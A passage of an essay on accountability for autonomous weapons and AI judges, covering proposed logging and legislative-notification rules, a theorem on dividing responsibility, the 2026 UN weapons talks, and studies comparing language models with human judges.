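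This rule would lead to almost no extra deaths, since the form takes minutes to fill in and software could do most of it. The log makes carelessness easier to prove, and it also shows when everyone was careful, which gives the relatives an explanation if they are allowed to see it. Armies have a poor record of disclosure, as the Pentagon's delay over Minab shows, so somebody outside the chain of command should hold a copy.

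The UN text has become weaker on this point. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft's recognition that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of September 2026 drops all references to traceability, explainability, predictability and reliability. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

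### Telling the legislature

In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that someone had assessed proportionality, and describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could also question the technical reviewers in closed session, because it is harder for several people to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to fake a written summary. The committee would then publish a redacted finding.

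Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often bar them from examining particular operations. Australia's committee may not review any, and Britain's can review one only if the prime minister agrees that it is over. The exception is the US intelligence committees, which could receive a notice about covert action but not about operations under military command. Malik and colleagues prefer to build on Canada's law, under which a minister can delay a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends.

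The proposal would be different for physical weapons. The US Congress gets only a quarterly briefing on offensive cyber operations, but the defence secretary must already notify it within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations, mainly attempts to kill or capture particular people. An autonomous weapon attacks a category of target, however, so the 48-hour rule might not cover it.

The scale of robot use is a bigger difficulty. Ukraine's ground robots carried out over 1,000 missions a day in November 2026. No committee could examine thousands of launches by autonomous weapons, so the notice would have to cover each new combination of weapon, target profile and area. It would also have to go to a committee that oversees the armed forces. Germany's intelligence committee would not qualify because it has no authority over the army's cyber forces or its drones.

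Secrecy seems less of an obstacle, because an explosion is harder to hide than a computer virus. The public will often know that an attack happened, but not whether a machine chose the target. Notification would reveal that without delaying any attack. The main weakness is that governments might avoid the duty to notify by how they classify a weapon. Malik and colleagues admit that if the duty depends on an internal finding, an executive can decline to make one, so they want authorisation itself to trigger the duty. They also exempt purely defensive tools, and a government could apply that label too broadly.

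### A proof that no rule can work

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that for some combinations of people and AI, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions:

- People or machines bear responsibility only for outcomes they helped to cause.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability to predict the outcome allows.
- Someone bears more than a trivial share for every type of outcome.
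- The shares for every type of outcome add up to the whole.

The proof assumes that an AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human direction and following its own policy. It also assumes that people and AI influence each other in a loop, and that every AI agent is autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy, Λ, by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, which are how often the agent does things its supervisor wouldn't approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

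The conditions conflict when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of agents in the smallest loop. Roughly, if each agent can foresee at most a share 1 − Λ of what happens, together they can bear at most *n*(1 − Λ) of the responsibility. With four agents and Λ = 0.8, they can bear at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so a fifth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Extra audits don't help unless they reduce autonomy. Below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga show how to divide responsibility properly. They also confirmed their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, but these were built to follow the model, so the results provide little evidence about real armies.

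Present weapons seem to fall far below the threshold. The officer who launches a loitering munition can't see what its sensor detects, so the munition's beliefs might score 0.9 for independence. But if only one launch in 1,000 ends in an attack she wouldn't have approved, its autonomy is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, while the lowest possible threshold, for a loop of two, is 0.5. The officer and the munition may not form a loop at all, because she can't influence it after launch and it sends her no information. Targeting software such as Maven is more likely to form a loop with its users, since the results of one day's strikes shape the next day's list, but its autonomy stays low as long as people really choose among its suggestions. A group of AI agents that planned a campaign alongside staff officers could come closer to the threshold.

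Militaries also don't accept all four conditions. The US Navy relieves captains of command for collisions that happen while they are asleep, and strict liability, as in Crootof's war torts, doesn't depend on foresight either. People who accept that a death can be an accident with no one to blame don't need the shares of blame to add up. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves point to legal rules that make several defendants jointly liable for one harm. Their theorem therefore supports premise 6 only for much more autonomous systems, and only if accountability has to rest on individuals. It does suggest that tight limits matter more than logs because, unlike logs, they can lower a weapon's autonomy.

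### What governments require now

In 2019 the states in the UN talks endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Under that principle, an officer can't blame the weapon, but anyone existing law would acquit would still be acquitted.

The text that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 is more detailed. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said the description depends on what a system can do, not what its makers intended. It covers weapons that select objects from a category, which would include the munition that searches for a type of truck. A weapon aimed at a particular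 formation that officers have identified themselves is treated differently.

At the same meeting, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. Other states may disagree, but an army could accept the phrase without changing much.

The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites the 25 January 2023 version as the US rule. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack, but senior officials must approve many new types before development and again before use. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive because it isn't a law, which is one reason ARI wants Congress to set a minimum standard.

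Britain's rules of November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight". Its wider policy refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove. The word "appropriate" lets both countries treat shooting down a missile differently from attacking a truck, but it also makes it hard to say when an officer has broken the rule.

A supplier can also impose limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose targets on its own. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

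The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses. But a company may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and refusing an unsafe use is a form of active responsibility. The refusal is a fragile safeguard, since the army can find another supplier. It also did not cover decision support, so it did not prevent the use of Claude inside Maven during the Iran war.

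### Geneva, 21 November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By September, 70 members (about 55 percent) supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations at the November conference.

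*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the drafts is specific. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30.

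The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and government experts are due to report back in 2028. They did not decide whether it will be binding, what it will contain or whether it will forbid anything. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

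| Who | What they wanted | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil and allies | Negotiations on a binding protocol | Technology is moving faster than diplomacy, and separate national interpretations could undermine the law |
| Russia | More discussion, no new restrictions | Existing law already applies, the weapons could reduce harm, and each state should choose its own form of control |
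| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines | In an earlier vote on military AI, it opposed moving towards a global governance regime |
| Türkiye | A non-binding framework | The text should record where states agree, without adding obligations |

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the reasons Russia and Austria gave at a preparatory meeting in September. The American reason comes from a 2025 vote against a UN resolution, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, so it may not fully explain the US position in Geneva. Stanciuc also cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Israel resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument".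 China had asked in September for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Russia's first reason is partly right, because the laws of war do apply to autonomous weapons and a new treaty that only repeated them would add little. But those laws don't require a log, a maximum search area or a published test, and they don't define careless programming as a war crime. Russia's claim that such weapons could reduce harm is an argument for testing them, since nobody can know whether they reduce harm without measuring their error rate.

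Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it watered down. Løvold thinks countries wanting a treaty will now have to negotiate it elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban. A treaty without them would still bind its members and might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would do little to restrain the armies most likely to use them.

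A state can adopt most of the five rules without a treaty. A parliament could require tests, logs and notification next year, at little risk to its soldiers. Strict limits on targets are harder to adopt alone, because an army that follows them may have to send soldiers to do what its enemy does with machines.

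## What does the comparison tell us about AI judges?

Courts face a choice much like the one armies face. A program that decided lawsuits or set prison sentences might be quicker, cheaper and more consistent than a judge, but if it sent the wrong person to prison, there might be nobody to blame. People have used each case to draw lessons about the other.

### From courts to war

Asaro begins with the right to due process. No law anticipates every case, so judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries have to work out how a law's general words apply to particular facts. In his view, due process is essentially the right to question a rule, or the way someone applies it, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". A program has no human understanding to appeal to, so he concludes that no level of performance would justify replacing a human judge with a machine.

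Asaro then extends this to killing. He argues that the laws of war require more than sorting people into civilians and combatants. They also require someone to consider the lives that an attack may take. In his view, a commander may pass this duty to another person, whom the commander must then supervise, but not to a machine. Better machines would change his answer to whether a machine could make such decisions well, but not to whether it ought to make them.

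The due-process argument is much stronger against AI judges than against autonomous weapons. A defendant can speak, call witnesses and appeal. An enemy soldier asleep in his barracks has none of these rights even when a human fires the shell that kills him, so a machine can't take them away. At most, a machine deprives him of consideration by an officer who has never seen him.

Asaro also wrote in 2012 that no known program could weigh conflicting legal perspectives, and that such a program might be impossible. Language models now write competent legal opinions, so that part of his case is out of date, but his main claim doesn't depend on it.

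### From weapons to courts

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in the other direction, from autonomous weapons and surgical robots to courts. They give the human in charge three roles:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents or corrects the machine's mistakes.
- As an *accountability attractor*, the human makes sure that someone can answer for any harm.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that decisions about people's freedom, welfare and property come from a moral agent.

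One person may fill some of these roles but not others. The officer who launches a loitering munition can answer for the launch, but she may be unable to stop the munition from diving at the wrong truck. An appeal judge can correct a program's ruling even though she had no part in making it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini then describe four levels of automation for courts.

| Level | Who decides | Where they would allow it |
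|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human judge, with a program's support | Anywhere, if the judge has proper training and can understand the program |
| L1 | A program suggests a ruling and a judge approves it or gives reasons for departing from it | Routine matters, and at most decisions about liberty or family life |
| L2 | A program issues a binding ruling and a human checks it only if a party asks | Routine matters, such as whether evidence is admissible |
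| L3 | A program issues a binding and final ruling | Only rights that people may give up, with everyone's informed consent |

They also want more human control over programs that are hard to predict, such as those based on deep learning. Applied strictly, this requirement would keep nearly all of today's language models at L0.

L2 has no counterpart in war, because a family that has been killed can't ask a human to review the decision, as a tenant who loses her case can. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) also treats appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard, and suggests that AI might handle repetitive small claims filed on digital forms.

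L1 has a weakness that Amoroso and Tamburrini don't discuss. If a judge has to write reasons only when she disagrees with the program, agreeing is less work, which adds to any automation bias. It would be better if she recorded her own view first, as the West Point cadets did before they saw the AI's advice.

### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Asaro, Amoroso and Tamburrini all object to leaving a grave decision about a person to a machine, even an accurate one. In a 2018 essay, Human Rights Watch applies this objection to both weapons and prison sentences. It concedes that a well-trained algorithm may be more "rational" than a hungry, angry or prejudiced judge, but argues that relieving the judge of responsibility for taking away years of someone's liberty offends human dignity, and that a fair judgment requires truly hearing the accused. The Nation (2026) similarly objects that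 robot judges "are not deliberating; they're just computing".

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this right should apply even more strongly in court.

But the people at risk may care more about errors than about whether a human decides. Suppose a judge convicts 10 of every 100 innocent defendants and a program convicts 6. An innocent defendant could reasonably choose the program, and feel that a wrongful conviction would damage his dignity far more than the lack of a human judge. Similarly, a civilian could reasonably prefer living near an accurate machine to living near a frightened soldier.

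A little evidence suggests that some people would choose this way. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), people played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund or break the rules and face a penalty. Rule-breakers preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when their violation was serious and the size of the penalty was uncertain. Players mostly found human and algorithmic penalties equally fair, but they thought better of humans who chose a milder penalty. A penalty in a game is much less serious than prison, and people who know they are guilty may want something other than accuracy.

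The dignity argument is still stronger in court than in war. A judge can listen to a defendant, explain the sentence and condemn the crime on behalf of the community, whereas a pilot does none of this for the people below. A judge may also refuse to make the decision the law seems to require. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* calls this conscience and imagines the judge saying, "I cannot do this. There must be another way."

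### How the trade-off changes

AI judges differ from robot soldiers in several ways. One is that judging is rarely dangerous, though judges sometimes receive threats, so AI judges would not offer the main benefit of robots in war, which is keeping soldiers out of danger.

| Part of the trade-off | In war | In court | Does the difference favour AI judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What machines might save | Soldiers' and perhaps civilians' lives | Delay, expense, bias and error | No, because less is usually at stake |
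| Reason to leave the human out | Jamming, or only seconds to act | Cost and backlog | No, because a human can nearly always decide |
| Punishment for honest human errors | Rare | Almost none | Yes, because there is little to lose |
| Explanation that people get now | Often none | A hearing and usually reasons | No, because there is more to lose |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a death | Often possible | Yes |
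| Wider effects | Perhaps more wars | More lawsuits, and case law that stops changing | Unclear |

How much these differences matter depends on how many errors an AI judge would avoid.

### Do AI judges make fewer mistakes?

The best evidence comes from experiments that give language models tests already run on real judges. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) used an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was modelled on that of a Yugoslav general convicted of aiding war crimes. In some versions the defendant was a Croat who regretted the war and helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in others he was a Serb who mocked the tribunal. The researchers also varied whether precedent supported upholding the conviction.

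When the precedent supported conviction, the judges upheld the unrepentant defendant's conviction every time but the sympathetic defendant's only 40 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 96 and 100 percent of runs. Law students decided much as the model did. The groups of judges were tiny, the precedent wasn't strictly binding, and remorse might have had some legal relevance. But none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

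In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case. A passenger was severely injured in a car crash, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. A judge in Wyoming must use the law of the place where the crash happened. A judge in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the original researchers took to be the state where both people lived.

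OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who took the same test did so 52 percent of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's vaguer standard has only one right answer. If each version of the case counts equally, the judges followed Wyoming's clear rule about 77 percent of the time and South Dakota's standard about 45 percent. Getting a one-line rule wrong nearly a quarter of the time is still a poor result, though the judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

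The judges tended to depart from the law in one direction, applying the Kansas cap in 31 percent of cases when the law called for it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. If so, it is debatable whether these departures were errors. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken the test, and courts in other states have struck down similar caps.

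This illustrates Amoroso and Tamburrini's worry that case law could stagnate. An AI judge that always applied the cap would have followed the law perfectly, but law changes partly because judges find its results unacceptable. Leaving appeals to humans would address much of this worry, since higher courts make most of the changes. Consistency also has some value, because an accident victim's $500,000 shouldn't depend on which judge she gets.

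Not all models did as well as GPT-5. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the shared home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. A judge who made the same mistake would get only her own cases wrong. If all of Wyoming's courts relied on GPT-4.1, they would get every case of this kind wrong, just as a faulty target profile affects every weapon that uses it.

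The results are more mixed in bail hearings, where a judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that stricter judges jail extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, probably because it left out much of the randomness in their choices. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. But recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk-scoring tool, were harsher than the decisions judges made on their own, and more often wrong.

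*Man and machine* also finds that such tools have changed judges' decisions only slightly or not at all. This is a problem for Asaro's suggestion that good software should advise a human, because advice can't reduce errors if judges ignore it.

### Who answers for a bad ruling?

In 1971, a mother in Indiana asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter. He approved it the same day without a hearing, and the girl went into hospital believing surgeons would remove her appendix. She learned the truth after she married and couldn't conceive. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled she could not sue the judge, because approving the request was a judicial act.

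This immunity is deliberate, because a judge who feared lawsuits might favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue. Judges can be disciplined, but rarely are. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, and by 2025 it had removed eight in more than two centuries. Victims of judicial error do not always receive compensation either. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, cite a count of at least 21 US states that paid nothing to people wrongly convicted, though the number has since fallen.

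Replacing judges with AI would sacrifice almost no accountability if accountability means punishment. There is much more to lose if it means explanation, because judges usually hear cases in public, give reasons and have a higher court above them.

A program can give reasons too, and Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate. Those reasons may not be what produced the ruling, but the same is true of the reasons judges give. In the war-crimes case, sympathy affected the outcome and none of the judges mentioned it. A program is easier to check in one respect, because a defence lawyer could change the defendant's nationality, run the case again and see whether the ruling changes, which is impossible with a judge.

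That helps only if the lawyer has access to the program. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score from a program called COMPAS at sentencing, even though the company that made it kept the formula secret. In 2019 Italy's highest administrative court was stricter in a case about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the court required that citizens and judges be able to understand how such a program reaches its decisions.

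### AI in courts and arbitration in 2026

Judges already use AI, mostly as an assistant. In a Northwestern University survey released in March 2026, more than 60 percent of the federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22 percent used one weekly or daily, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* reports that courts are trying language models for legal research, drafting, anonymising documents and sorting cases. It warns that models trained on past judgments can inherit and amplify the biases in those judgments.

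Ordinary courts still seem to have no full AI judges. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing one, though news reports often name the country as an exception. China's courts use AI widely, but their supreme court's rules forbid it to decide cases in a judge's place. Lim and Akdemir (2026) warn in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that principles such as transparency and fairness mean different things in Chinese courts than in American, British and Australian ones. Similar rules may therefore give different protection in practice.

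When AI causes an error, the judge who signed the order is formally responsible. In 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey admitted that one of his orders contained invented case law, and said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order that named the wrong parties and included allegations nobody had made. A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order citing law that doesn't exist. The state's judicial conduct commission would decide how much the judge was to blame and whether to impose a penalty. The bill's sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, says it would be the first such law in the country.

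Lawyers have less protection. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose filing in a murder appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In California, an appeals court appointed a judge to investigate AI errors in four criminal cases, as Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*.

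Private arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides argue only in writing. A human arbitrator reviews each draft award before it becomes final, so the system is close to L1.

Arbitration is a less fair place to experiment with AI judges than the parties' agreement to it suggests. Arbitrators in the United States have much the same immunity as judges, and courts will set aside an award for corruption or bias but not usually for an ordinary legal mistake. Consumers and employees also often agree to arbitration in contracts they haven't read, which falls short of the informed consent that Amoroso and Tamburrini require for final rulings by a machine.

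### What an appeal can repair

Suppose judges decide 10 of every 100 cases wrongly and a program decides 6 wrongly. Half the people who wrongly lose then appeal, and human appeal judges correct 80 percent of the errors that reach them.

| Who decides first | Errors at first | Errors left after any appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, with appeal | 10 | 6.0 |
| Program, without appeal | 6 | 6.0 |
| Program, with appeal | 6 | 3.6 |
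| Program, with appeal judges who correct only 20 percent | 6 | 5.4 |

The program has an advantage over the judges only if its rulings can be appealed. It then leaves far fewer errors than they do, unless the appeal judges trust it too much. (The example ignores correct rulings that appeal courts wrongly overturn.) Premise 6 of the trade-off, that no rule or design could keep both the benefit and the accountability, is therefore much less plausible in court than in war.

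However, appeals can't give back years in prison or a childhood spent with the wrong parent, and executions are as final as air strikes. Many people also can't afford to appeal, or don't know that they have grounds to.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage automated decisions can do before anyone reverses them. From 2015 the government used a crude automated calculation, without AI, to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. It made unlawful claims worth more than A$1.7 billion against over 400,000 people. The government later refunded what it had collected and cancelled the rest. But a royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving the demands.

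Cheap rulings could also lead to more cases, and enough extra cases would bring the number of errors back up, just as extra strikes could in war. The increase might still be worthwhile if the new cases came from tenants and workers who could never afford to sue before, but it would be harder to defend if they came from debt collectors who sued everyone on a list because it cost almost nothing.

### What people think of AI judges

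Americans are wary of AI in court. In a 2018 Pew survey summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 56 percent found automated risk scores for people seeking parole unacceptable, and 42 percent found them acceptable. A 2024 study in the same review found a general preference for human judges, though members of ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. According to the news site Innovation Origins, about 6,000 participants rated human judges 4.4 out of 7 for fairness on average, and AI judges slightly lower. The gap shrank when the AI judge offered a hearing or gave decisions that people could interpret, and in some circumstances people thought an AI court was no less fair than a human one. Much of what they valued in a human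 judge was apparently the chance to speak and to understand the result.

Lima and colleagues studied blame in two experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read about real defendants in Florida who had applied for bail. An AI or a human advised the judge in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human, but thought the human had more authority, more of the necessary skills and a greater duty to protect the defendant's rights or prevent new crimes.

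Kneer and Christen's participants, by contrast, held a robot pilot less responsible than a human one. The results may differ because there was little blame to divide in the bail cases. When a released defendant commits another crime, people mainly blame him. Lima and colleagues also asked only about the adviser in their first experiment, so their results don't show whether a judge who follows an AI's advice is blamed less.

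The study's participants agreed most strongly that the AI or human should justify its decision, and least strongly that it should take blame or pay compensation. That suits courts well, since they are best at providing explanations.

Adding a human judge reassures people even when she does very little. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a human had the final say over an algorithm's recommendation, participants on the whole thought the process as fair as purely human judging, even if the human barely reviewed the recommendation. Human oversight closed the whole gap in perceived fairness among white and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals, some of whom may have had less confidence in human judges to begin with. The researchers call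 the danger "human-washing". A court could win the public's trust by having a judge glance at each ruling before signing it, without catching any more of the algorithm's mistakes.
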